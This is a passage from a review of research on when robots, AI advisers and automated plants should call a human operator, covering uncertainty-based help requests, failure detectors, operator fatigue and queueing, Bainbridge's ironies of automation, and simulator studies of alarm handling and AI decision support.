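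Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so options with a confidence of at least 0.3 stay. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.5 and the metal one 0.35, both options stay and the robot asks for help.

The guarantee holds if the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples. Its shortfall is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 341st is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. An unreliable model keeps this guarantee but asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, Ren and colleagues' main model needed help in 67% of trials, while GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, needed it in 86%.

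In the kitchen trials with a real robot, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Without help, the figures were 62% and 51%. The guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution by the gripper. It also assumes the person always answers correctly. If the person chose wrongly in 5% of calls, the plan success rate could fall by about another three points.

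### Detecting a robot's failure before it happens

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) points out that KnowNo's approach, built for choosing among high-level actions, does not carry over directly to these models. *INSIGHT* instead uses the uncertainty in individual pieces of the model's output to decide when to call for help.

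Other successors watch the robot for signs that it is about to fail. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, argue that novelty alone is a poor trigger, since a robot can succeed in a strange scene and fail in an ordinary one. They combine two signals. One is the distance between the model's internal state and the states it produced on its training data. The other is disagreement between successive plans. Such robots plan several movements ahead but carry out only the first few before planning again, and if the plans keep contradicting each other, the robot is probably in trouble. Neither signal needs recordings of failures, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect.

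Seligmann and colleagues tested this on six real tasks with about 80 runs each. A score of 1 means the detector caught every failure without a false alarm. It scored 1.00 for one model on a kitchen task and 0.63 for another model on a task with cups. A manufacturer therefore could not assume that a detector that works on one job would also work on another.

A correct alarm can also come too late. To measure timing, researchers have to mark when each failure began. *FailureSpot* (2026) did this by hand, frame by frame. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used an AI model to label 3,180 runs at about one cent per failed run. They trained a small detector on the moments before each failure, and counted a detection as early only if it came by the time the mistake became apparent or a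 person would have taken over. On a real robot, the detector caught 48% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones, averaged over false-alarm rates of up to 40%.

Their detector also sets its threshold to meet two targets, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of early detections. On familiar tasks, both targets held whenever the method set a threshold, but it set none in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the target. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of the runs with a threshold, compared with at most 21% for earlier conformal methods. The limit can fail on new tasks because they do not come from the same source as the calibration examples, and the counting argument behind KnowNo fails for the same reason.

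Even a detector that meets its targets can mostly raise false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out what an alarm means:

share of alarms that are real = *fd* / (*fd* + (1 − *f*) × *a*)

If 10% of a robot's runs fail, and its detector catches 80% of those failures but also raises an alarm on 20% of successful runs, only 31% of alarms are real. If the robot improves until 1% of runs fail and the detector stays the same, only 4% of alarms are real, which gives the operator more reason to ignore them.

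Both groups worked with objects such as cups, bowls and toy food, not on production lines. Factory work is more repetitive, which should help a detector, but a change of product would give it a new task.

### Language-model agents in process control

Most research on language-model agents in process plants aims to make calling an operator unnecessary. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes agents that propose a control action, validate it and try again if it fails, so that the plant can recover from unexpected events without a person. *From Detection to Action* (2026) examines whether agents can write a recovery plan after a fault, validate it before carrying it out, and finish soon enough to be useful, a time limit that operators also face.

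*Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes existing agents as still limited in process decision-making and control, because conditions keep changing and the work demands strict accuracy. If the system validates an agent's plans, an obvious option is that it could call the operator after a plan fails several times. By then, however, the agent has used part of the available time, and the operator receives a problem that the software has already failed to solve.

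### One operator and many robots

A plant rarely assigns one person to each robot, so an operator may get several calls at once. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated both the 100 robots and their ten supervisors. Their method sends help first to robots that are stuck, then to those that are most uncertain, then to those most at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, it reverses part of this order and leaves stuck robots waiting, because the fleet learns more from demonstrations than from resets. The method achieved up to 8.8 times as much successful work per unit of supervision as the alternatives.

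With four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. The robots had to push a cube to a target, and a person could often choose between several equally good pushes. The robots' control program learned from these varied examples and became uncertain even where no help was needed.

The order of calls matters less if there are too many of them. Take 20 robots that each call twice an hour, and one operator who needs a minute per call on average. The operator is busy 40 minutes in every 60, a share *u* of two thirds. In the simplest queueing model, the mean wait before the operator starts on a call is:

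mean wait = handling time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

| Calls per robot per hour | Operator busy | Mean wait | Calls that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 2 minutes | 13% |
| 2.7 | 90% | 9 minutes | 55% |

A 35% rise in calls makes the wait four and a half times as long. If the time budget is five minutes, more than half the calls now get an answer too late. A second operator sharing the same queue would cut the nine-minute wait to about 15 seconds.

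The model assumes that calls arrive independently and at random, that handling times vary widely around their average (following an exponential distribution), and that the operator takes calls in order, loses no time switching and never takes a break. A shared cause, such as a bad batch of cardboard, would violate the first assumption and lengthen the wait. The model also assumes that a waiting robot keeps generating calls, as it might if it set the doubtful item aside and carried on. If each robot instead stops until the operator comes, the plant loses output, but the robot makes no further calls while it waits, and the mean waits are only about 1.3 and 2.2 minutes.

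A longer queue also raises the threshold for asking. If each minute of delay costs €1 and the original €4 includes the two-minute wait, a nine-minute wait raises *k* to €11 and the threshold from 7% to 10.5%. A robot that doesn't account for the queue will make calls that cost more than they save.

### The person who answers

Most of these methods treat the operator's error rate as fixed. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If the tray operator's error rate rises from 5% to 15% over a shift, the threshold should rise from 7% to 17%. A machine that still uses 7% will hand over a tray it has a 10% chance of misjudging. The expected cost is then €34, compared with €20 if the machine had decided itself.

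Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how a person's accuracy changes over a session and tracks whether their recent answers were right. They tested it on image labelling, with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. It raised the combined accuracy of person and machine by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, although the smallest could not be distinguished from chance. Most of the benefit came from learning how accuracy changes over the session. The system can measure a person's accuracy only on the cases it passes to them, so if it stops calling a tired operator, it cannot detect when the operator has recovered.

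*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person who gets more tired with each call, so the system has to save its calls for the cases that need them most. On all the image collections tested, this system beat methods that assume the person's accuracy stays constant. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the fatigue curves themselves. On one collection, the simulated person's accuracy fell from a peak of 80–100% to as low as 40–50% and did not recover during the session, a steep decline that favours a method designed to account for fatigue.

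Operators can fail for reasons other than tiredness. Hoque, Chen and colleagues assume that supervisors can switch between robots instantly and have perfect situation awareness, meaning that they fully understand what each robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. Kondratyev and colleagues did not measure workload or trust on their ship. The volunteers playing the card game came closest to being distracted operators, but they were told to pause the game whenever a robot called.

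## Why taking over is hard, according to theory

Most methods for deciding when a machine should call an operator assume that the operator can take over competently and immediately. Psychologists have doubted this since at least the early 1980s. They argue that automation erodes the abilities operators need to take over, so operators may be least ready to step in when a system has run well for a long time. This argument combines several claims about skill, attention and trust. Each could be true or false independently of the others, and they call for different remedies.

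### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known version comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page article mainly about process plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, she observes, yet still leave them every task that nobody knows how to automate. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over in abnormal conditions.
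2. To take over, the operator needs manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
3. Skill and knowledge fade without use, and the picture takes time to build.
4. Automation removes the daily work that kept all of them fresh.
5. When a call comes, something is probably wrong with the process, so controlling it is harder than usual.

The operator therefore faces a harder task than before automation and is less able to do it. Bainbridge calls this a paradox, because only someone who is already controlling the process can do the job.

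Skill decay, the loss of ability through lack of use, shows in how an operator moves a process to a new setting. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments and the process settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots and then corrects too far, so the process swings around the target. After years of monitoring, a former expert may control the process like a beginner again, and will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their last clumsy correction. Bridges and colleagues assume a similar decline in the formula they use for alarm responses, in which an operator who practises once a year is about 4.4 times as likely to fail as one who practises monthly.

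Operators also lose their knowledge of the process. Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching can make up for this, because people understand and remember what they are taught poorly unless they use it. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Those former manual operators are now at or near retirement.

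Operators need minutes, rather than years, to build a picture of the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The operator of the filling tank described earlier has ten minutes in all. Someone who has to act that fast can use only a small part of what a manual operator would have known.

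As Bainbridge recognises, the claim about lost practice does not hold everywhere, because frequent alarms give operators plenty of experience. The dairy machines that stopped every 4.5 minutes kept their operators in practice, at least for the usual faults. Operators who are called only once a year do not get this practice, so the systems that need people least often may require the most operator training.

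### Watching a computer control the process

Engineers call the operator's new job supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define it in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* as setting the starting conditions, monitoring a computer and adjusting it from time to time, while the computer runs the control loop. They compare the computer to a knowledgeable staff member between the operator and the process. The operator does less by hand, but the system still depends on the operator's decisions, which can be wrong.

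This division of work does not by itself imply that the operator will fail. The first difficulty is monitoring. Citing experiments on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals, Bainbridge concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Monitoring therefore has to be left to an automatic alarm, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm is broken. Plants have tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

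Operators also cannot check the decisions of a computer that works faster than they do and takes more factors into account. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Good control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a reactor's cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens the cooling valve wider and the temperature stays on target. The temperature starts to climb only once the valve is fully open, so the operator learns of the problem hours after it began. Bainbridge proposes that the automation should detect unusual movements of its controls, such as the valve, as well as unusual temperatures.

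### Out of the loop

An operator may respond badly even to an alarm loud enough to hear. The psychological account of the operator who is "out of the loop" tries to explain why. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, apply the term to anyone who no longer has direct, real-time control, and connect it with declining vigilance, complacency, loss of situation awareness and skill decay.

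Complacency means trusting the automation too much, usually because it has been very reliable. It differs from declining vigilance, which comes from watching for too long, so a rested operator at the start of a shift can still be complacent. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, discuss the mind's related tendency to drift to matters unrelated to the task. None of these lapses has to be a character flaw. An operator with other duties who rarely checks a reliable controller may be dividing attention sensibly, but will still be late to respond when it fails.

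Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, judged that the most likely cause of lost situation awareness was the shift from active to passive processing. A passenger who has watched every turn of a journey may be unable to drive the route alone because they never had to choose a turn. If this is right, better alarms will not be enough, because the operator has seen the information but not actively processed it.

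Kaber and Endsley therefore want to keep operators involved in the work. They split control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and describe ten levels of automation that divide these functions differently between person and computer. At the level they call "batch processing", the person devises and chooses the plan and the computer executes it. At "supervisory control", the computer devises, chooses and executes the plan, and the person only helps to monitor. A company that follows their advice automates less than it could.

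### Fewer failures, worse recoveries

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley generalised these ideas into an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely operators are to be aware of what matters and able to take over. The psychologist Chris Wickens similarly claims that automation improves routine performance but makes the outcome worse when something unusual happens, which he calls the "lumberjack effect".

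Neither claim implies that more automation does more harm overall. That depends on a product:

unrecovered failures = failures × chance that the operator does not recover

Suppose a controller fails ten times a year and the operator misses one recovery in ten, which leaves one unrecovered failure a year. A better controller fails once a year, but the operator is now out of practice and misses half the recoveries, which leaves an average of 0.5 unrecovered failures a year. Unrecovered failures have halved even though the operator is five times as likely to miss a recovery. If the operator missed every recovery, there would be one unrecovered failure a year, the same as with the old controller. With the operator missing half the recoveries, the new controller would do more damage only if each unrecovered failure were more than twice as harmful as before. This is possible because an automatic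 system can hide a fault until it is severe.

If the conundrum is correct, a company that automates a plant further cannot keep using the old probability of operator failure in its risk calculations.

### The "magic human"

Trentesaux and Millot (2016), in *A Human-Centred Design to Break the Myth of the "Magic Human"*, apply the criticism to factories. They argue that designers of intelligent manufacturing systems deliberately ignore the operator while the system works, then assume that the same person has "magic capabilities" to fix difficult situations, even though the operator lacks the information needed to decide. According to a research project at UPHF, a French university, these capabilities would include perfect observations, decisions and actions.

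People do sometimes rescue a process, as the operator with the wet sponge did, but the operators on the previous shift never found the cause. It is a mistake to design a plant that needs such rescues.

Trentesaux and Millot want designers to define the operator's role at the start of a project. Sidorenko, Motsch and colleagues (2023), in *The MAS4AI framework for human-centered agile and smart manufacturing*, list their recommendations:

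- Keep the operator aware of the situation at all times.
- Avoid repetitive actions and decisions.
- Clear up rare situations, for which the operator is poorly prepared, as early and as far as possible.
- Regulate mental workload to prevent overload, stress, fatigue and boredom.
- Adapt the level of automation to the situation and to the operator's competence.

These aims are sensible, but they conflict. By Bainbridge's argument, repetitive calls keep an operator in practice, and a designer who removes both the repetitive and the rare calls leaves the operator little to do. Flexible production is also likely to bring unforeseen situations, which no one can resolve in advance. In *Designing intelligent manufacturing systems through Human-Machine Cooperation principles*, Trentesaux and Millot, with Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues, addressed part of the problem by building and testing a system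 to help operators cooperate with self-organising production.

Engineers already know this criticism, but *Data in context* (2021), on operators in networked factories, finds that Bainbridge's ironies have not influenced the design of many real applications. A decade after the "magic human", *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design* (Hirsch-Kreinsen, 2026) still treats the joint design of technology, work and organisation as an open issue for Industry 4.0.

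### The case for asking only occasionally

*From Interaction to Intervention* (Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, 2018) argues that people rely on too many automated processes to monitor them all, and that constant monitoring would mostly bring no extra benefit. It proposes designing for the exceptions, with timely alarms, clear options and immediately visible effects. If the same intervention keeps recurring, somebody should change the system, which is what the yoghurt line needed.

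Herrmann and colleagues also suggest limits on overrides. Truck drivers often switch off emergency braking systems that give too many false warnings. Under their proposal, a driver could suspend the system only briefly. In some settings, two people would be needed to start an intervention, but either one could end it. Herrmann and colleagues admit that the approach depends on users noticing in time that they need to act. It also does little to counter skill decay, since a clear list of options does not help an operator who has forgotten how to carry them out.

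Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, disputes the assumption that more automation means less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should seek a high level of both. One example would be a robot that plans its own movements but displays the plan and lets the operator change it. If such designs work, the conundrum is a common design failure that can be avoided.

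Training can also help, within limits. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the plant to supply intelligence.

Bainbridge's article also gives many of the reasons not to call the operator. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough, and if engineers cannot make one reliable and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Manual shutdown is usable when the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. The difficulty is greatest between these cases, in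 processes that cannot simply be stopped but leave the operator little time. Automating the fallback in such processes moves the problem to the designers, whose errors Bainbridge considers a major source of operating problems.

Hollnagel and Dekker, in *The ironies of human factors* (2024), raise a more basic objection, that the whole field treats variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control. They consider this variation indispensable, because training, procedures and automation would rarely work without it. Their view is a useful corrective to theories built around failure, because when a small adjustment prevents an accident, there is usually no accident report. But it does not show that operators can still make such adjustments after years of passive monitoring.

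### Learning systems

Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* that the old problems remain as long as people have to correct an AI system, whatever method the system uses. She adds five new ironies. The first, that AI is "still not that intelligent", rested partly on the ChatGPT of early 2023 and is now badly out of date. The other four concern systems that become more capable, adaptive or fluent, so progress in AI has made these ironies more relevant wherever a person still has to take over when the system fails.

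Endsley argues that people find it harder to understand a system that learns. Suppose a camera that sorts trays used to misjudge torn seals, and its operator learned to double-check them. After retraining, the camera handles seals well but misreads date codes, so the operator now checks the wrong thing. Endsley also argues that people judge their own situation awareness poorly, so they don't know when to look more closely. When a system recommends an answer, people tend to start from it and look for evidence for or against it. An AI agent that calls an operator after a failed repair and passes on its diagnosis could therefore mislead them.

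Explanations of the system's reasoning may take too long to read in an emergency. Endsley prefers displays that continuously show what the system perceives, how well it is performing and what it will do next. She also wants AI to recognise its limits, request help and hand over control in a way that gives people time to rebuild their awareness. That requires early detection, which the robot failure detector built by Podolinsky and colleagues often did not achieve.

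*De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), which concerns AI-assisted design, warns that efficient automation can disguise weaknesses its users already had. If the same holds on a production line, good output figures would reveal little about whether the operator could cope alone. *Human control of AI systems* calls supervision too limited a model and proposes that people and AI work as a team. Even in a team, however, a person who had not been controlling the process would need time to catch up.

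### Predictions that evidence could test

- **Skill decay:** operators who seldom take over will do it more slowly and less smoothly than those who do it often, and regular practice will close much of the gap. Skills that survived years without use would count against this.
- **Vigilance:** without alarms, operators will miss more signals after about half an hour of quiet monitoring. A reliable alarm should remove most of the loss.
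- **Passive processing:** given the same alarm and fault, operators who have just been controlling the process will diagnose it faster than those who have been watching. If a good display removes the difference, the theory is wrong about the cause or too pessimistic about the cure.
- **Complacency:** the longer a system has worked without error, the later operators will notice its first failure, even if they are rested and skilled.
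- **Lumberjack effect:** raising the level of automation will improve routine performance and worsen recovery. Designs that reliably improved both would support Shneiderman.
- **Automatic fallback:** where stopping is safe and cheap, plants that stop automatically will have fewer accidents than plants that ask an operator first.
- **Learning systems:** after an update, operators will misjudge which cases the system gets wrong until they have had training or time to relearn its limits.

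## Simulator experiments on operators who are asked to act

Faults in working plants rarely repeat exactly, so researchers cannot compare how different operators handle the same one. In a simulator, they can give the same fault to dozens of people, change one feature of the control room and count how many recover the process. The participants are usually students who expect something to go wrong and face no danger if they fail. These experiments are therefore better for comparing control-room designs than for estimating how often real operators fail.

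### Four kinds of support in a formaldehyde plant

In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues put 92 people in charge of a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 and analysed the results of 87 of them.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice | People analysed |
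|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Not prioritised | On paper | No | 22 |
| Prioritised alarms | Prioritised | On paper | No | 23 |
| On-screen procedures | Prioritised | On screen | No | 21 |
| AI advice | Prioritised | On screen | Yes | 21 |

Everyone faced the same three faults:

- **Pressure fault:** the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. A pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the operator has to set the inflow of nitrogen by hand to keep the pressure up.
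- **Nitrogen fault:** the main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and meanwhile reduce the pump's power so that the pressure falls less quickly.
- **Cooling fault:** a failure in the cooling water threatens to overheat the reactor and sets off an alarm flood. Nobody can repair it from the control room, so the operator has to keep the reactor's temperature down for 18 minutes, until a colleague in the plant is assumed to have fixed it.

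Prioritising the alarms made little difference in the first two faults. In the pressure fault, the group with prioritised alarms had fewer alarms than the basic group but no fewer failures, and in the nitrogen fault the two groups did not differ on any measure. In the alarm flood, however, the prioritised group failed less often (p = 0.034; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). Both groups had about the same number of alarms during the flood, so the benefit probably came from how the alarms were presented.

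A second result supports this one. In the cooling fault, the prioritised group had a longer "response time" (p = 0.002), which here means how long the operator kept the temperature under control, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds, so longer is better. In the pressure fault, the same label means the time until the operator's last correction to the nitrogen flow, so shorter is better. Amazu and colleagues discuss the longer time in the cooling fault as a drawback, but by their own definition it is a benefit, and it is statistically stronger than the difference in failures.

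These results still call for some caution, because Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests to compare the two groups, and one or two would be expected to give p-values below 0.05 by chance. They also treat it as a point in the prioritised group's favour that it acknowledged alarms more often, although they suggested earlier that acknowledging many alarms can be a sign of missing the critical one.

With the procedures on screen instead of on paper, people corrected the pressure fault sooner (p = 0.029), but failure rates did not differ significantly for any fault. In the nitrogen fault, the on-screen group had fewer poor performances but also fewer excellent ones. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* compares paper and on-screen procedures in two groups of 23 people, who each did three tasks of increasing difficulty. The group using paper had slightly better situation awareness and preferred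 its format. The group sizes match those in the formaldehyde experiment, so these may be the same people.

### AI advice before and during an alarm flood

The AI adviser in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) is built around a probabilistic model of the plant, based on physical equations and expert knowledge. If the nitrogen control is on automatic but the flow is too low, the readings conflict, and the model searches for a fault that would explain them. It then predicts how the pressure will change under different actions and recommends the one with the best expected result, such as setting the nitrogen flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error, picks an exact value, such as 5.6. The system discards this value if it falls outside the recommended range.

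Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested the adviser on 48 people, all of whom had on-screen procedures. The simulator, the faults and many of the statistical results match those for the last two groups in the later article by Amazu and colleagues. The two articles therefore probably describe largely the same people, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The times below are averages in seconds from the start of the fault, for 21 people in each group.

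| Measure | Without AI advice | With AI advice | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure fault: first action | 276 | 107 | Yes |
| Pressure fault: last correction | 339 | 259 | No |
| Nitrogen fault: first action | 267 | 63 | Yes |
| Nitrogen fault: switch to backup | 361 | 155 | Yes |
| Cooling fault: first action | 190 | 117 | No |
| Cooling fault: time under control | 788 | 680 | No |

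The advice saved minutes in the first two faults. Part of the saving may come from earlier detection, because time was measured from the start of the fault rather than from the alarm, and the adviser can report a fault before any alarm sounds. A plant company would benefit either way, but faster detection would not show that people think faster with advice.

The last row uses the definition from Amazu and colleagues, by which the group with AI advice lost control of the reactor sooner, though the difference could be due to chance. The data show no sign that the advice helped in the flood, where help mattered most. Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference in failures between the groups with and without advice (p = 0.176).

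They also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success, and the models disagree about the flood.

| Model and fault | Basic | Prioritised alarms | On-screen procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, pressure fault | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Bayesian network, nitrogen fault | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Bayesian network, cooling fault | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
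| Logistic regression, cooling fault | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The Bayesian network ranks prioritised alarms with paper procedures first in the flood, while the regression ranks AI advice first. One likely reason is that the regression has a single coefficient for the group number, so it treats the four set-ups as equal steps on a scale. This pushes its estimates towards steady improvement from one group to the next. The network does not assume equal steps, so its ranking is more credible, but with about 20 people in each group, neither ranking is reliable.

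### Workload and situation awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the adviser reduced workload, but the evidence is thin. Participants rated their mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration after each fault. Only frustration was significantly lower with advice, and the overall score did not differ. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, looked for physical signs of workload in 41 participants from the same project. Heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups. People with advice had smaller pupils during critical alarms (p = 0.003), which the researchers interpret as lower mental load, but pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the two groups were looking at different parts of the display.

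Participants with advice showed clearly worse situation awareness when an experimenter asked them during the fault what was happening and what would happen next. The groups did not differ when participants rated their own awareness after each fault. The experimenter's questions are the more convincing measure here because, as Endsley argues, people who have lost track of a process may not realise it.

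Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed 47 participants from the project. They report in the abstract that advice increased situation awareness, but in the results section that awareness was lower with advice. Eye tracking suggests a reason for the lower awareness, since participants with advice looked more at the suggestion than at the procedure during a critical alarm. These participants also had difficulty recovering the plant during the alarm flood.

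Lower awareness does little harm while the advice is right. The designers built the adviser's model around the same faults they used in the test, and its advice was correct apart from first guesses that it soon revised. The experiment therefore could not measure what happens when an operator follows bad advice or has to carry on after the adviser fails.

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the effects of automating more of a task. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it worsened situation awareness, and performance suffered more when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. The formaldehyde adviser recommends actions, so it is in the riskier category. A version that only identified the fault might preserve more awareness but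 slow the response somewhat.

None of the formaldehyde tests used a language model. An assistant based on one could advise operators on faults that no engineer had modelled, but operators would also find it hardest to tell whether its advice on those faults was wrong.

### Which behaviour predicted failure

Plants already record when operators acknowledge alarms, open displays and move valves. Amazu and colleagues tested whether these records could be used to tell when an operator was about to fail, without eye-trackers or body sensors. Their Bayesian network classified 89.5% of attempts correctly and identified 78% of the failures.

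The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the type of fault alone predicts most outcomes. By the network's estimates, people succeeded in about 99% of pressure faults, 83% of nitrogen faults and 35% of cooling faults. Someone who predicted failure for every cooling fault and success for the others would be right about 82% of the time without observing any behaviour.

The best predictors were the number of alarms and the type of fault. An alarm count taken over the whole attempt is partly a result of failure, since an overheating plant raises more alarms. To be useful as a warning, the count would have to predict failure from the first few minutes alone, which the analysis did not test.

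The time until the operator's first action did not predict failure in either model. Reacting quickly doesn't help if the action is wrong, so companies that judge operators by how fast they react to alarms may be measuring the wrong thing. The regression linked opening more displays with fewer failures. Operators who did this may have been looking for the cause of the fault, although Amazu and colleagues had suggested that the behaviour could be a sign of poor situation awareness. "Response time" was also a predictor, but its meaning is unclear because the analysis combined faults in which a long time is bad with one in which it is good.

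When the researchers added questionnaires, self-rated situation awareness became one of the strongest predictors and the alarm count dropped out. But participants filled in the questionnaires after each fault, and someone who has just watched a reactor overheat is likely to rate their awareness low, whatever they understood at the time.

### Trust and the decision to intervene

Participants in the formaldehyde study had to act because the automation had plainly failed. Operators often face a less obvious choice between leaving an automatic controller running and taking over from it. John Lee, Neville Moray and colleagues studied this choice in a series of experiments and found that it depended largely on how much operators trusted the automation and how confident they were in their own manual control. Their quantitative model covers continuous processes, and they had only preliminary data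 for discrete manufacturing.

Whether operators override a controller depends on both their trust in it and their confidence in themselves, so two operators with equal trust can behave differently. One who has little trust in the controller but even less self-confidence will probably leave it on, while a confident colleague will override it. Either judgement can be wrong. If years of monitoring erode an operator's skill but not their confidence, they may take over when they should not. They may also leave a failing controller on if their confidence falls faster than their skill.

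When the system makes a request, the operator also has to decide whether to believe it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested this in four experiments with 256 participants, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In the basic version, people did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while containers of a finished product went through a quality check about six times a minute. A red light meant that a container was probably faulty. The participant could send it for rework or let it pass.

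The detector caught 80% of faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40% of good ones. The researchers kept these rates fixed and varied the share of faulty containers. The share of alarms that are true is 10% if about 5% of containers are faulty and 90% if about 82% are. Participants learned how reliable the alarm was over 100 practice decisions, and the researchers then told them the exact figures.

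In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm before responding. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, most students responded to nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to only some, and three responded to nearly all.

Ignoring the alarm was reasonable under the rules of the experiment. Participants gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. With 10% true alarms, ignoring one earned 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 points on average, and responding lost the same amount. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic. In a plant, a missed fault is usually far worse than a needless response. With a 100-point penalty for a miss, ignoring an alarm would have lost 8.2 points on average and responding only 1.6. The experiment shows that people adapt to unreliable alarms,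 but it may exaggerate how often they would ignore an alarm about something dangerous.

### Letting operators check an alarm

In the second experiment, 80 people could open a menu to see an image showing whether the container was faulty. This took about eight seconds and interrupted the arithmetic. This time, nobody ignored nearly all alarms, even when only 10% were true. Most people checked most alarms, although the researchers had expected them to check little when an alarm was almost certainly false.

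Surprisingly, participants made better decisions when the alarm was less reliable. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when 10% were true, but to only 82% when 70% were true, because they trusted the more reliable alarm enough to skip the check. However, checking interfered with their other task, and when half or fewer of the alarms were true, they completed about 19% fewer orders than participants in the first experiment.

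Making the check longer changed little. In the third experiment the check took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 people ignored more than 80% of alarms. Giving participants a third task to do at the same time, in the fourth experiment, did affect how they responded. An operator in an alarm flood has plenty of other work, so a checking facility may help least when alarms are most numerous.

Participants also reacted to missed alarms. In the second experiment, they checked green lights significantly more often when the share that were correct fell from 98% to 93%. A few missed faults can therefore take up operators' time even when no alarm is active, because operators begin to monitor what the system was supposed to monitor.

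The practical lesson for plant companies is to give operators a quick way to verify an alarm, such as a camera view or a second sensor, and to try to reduce false alarms. The check in the experiment was always right, so a second sensor would have to be independent of the first.

### Students, short sessions and expected faults

Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants knew the chemistry but had never worked as control-room operators. Novices have more to gain from step-by-step advice, so the experiments may overstate how much an adviser would help experienced operators. But experienced operators may also have spare attention to question the advice, which could protect their situation awareness.

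The timing matters at least as much. In the formaldehyde experiment, the fault began 60 seconds after the start and each attempt lasted 15 to 18 minutes. Participants did not monitor a quiet process for half an hour, get used to a controller that had worked for months, or lose a skill through lack of practice. The experiment therefore compares ways of supporting an alert beginner but hardly tests the theories of vigilance, complacency and skill decay.

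Participants also expected problems. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, the red light came on in at least 42 of every 100 decisions, which together took about 13 minutes. That is more than 30 alarms in ten minutes, three times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. Operators who hear an alarm once a week may be slower to notice it but more inclined to take it seriously.

Failure rates from these experiments should therefore not go into a plant's risk calculation, but their range is still informative. The same people failed in about 1% of pressure faults and 65% of cooling faults, so a single failure rate for the operator, such as the usual one in ten, would have been badly wrong for both.

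### Why drivers' seconds do not transfer to a plant

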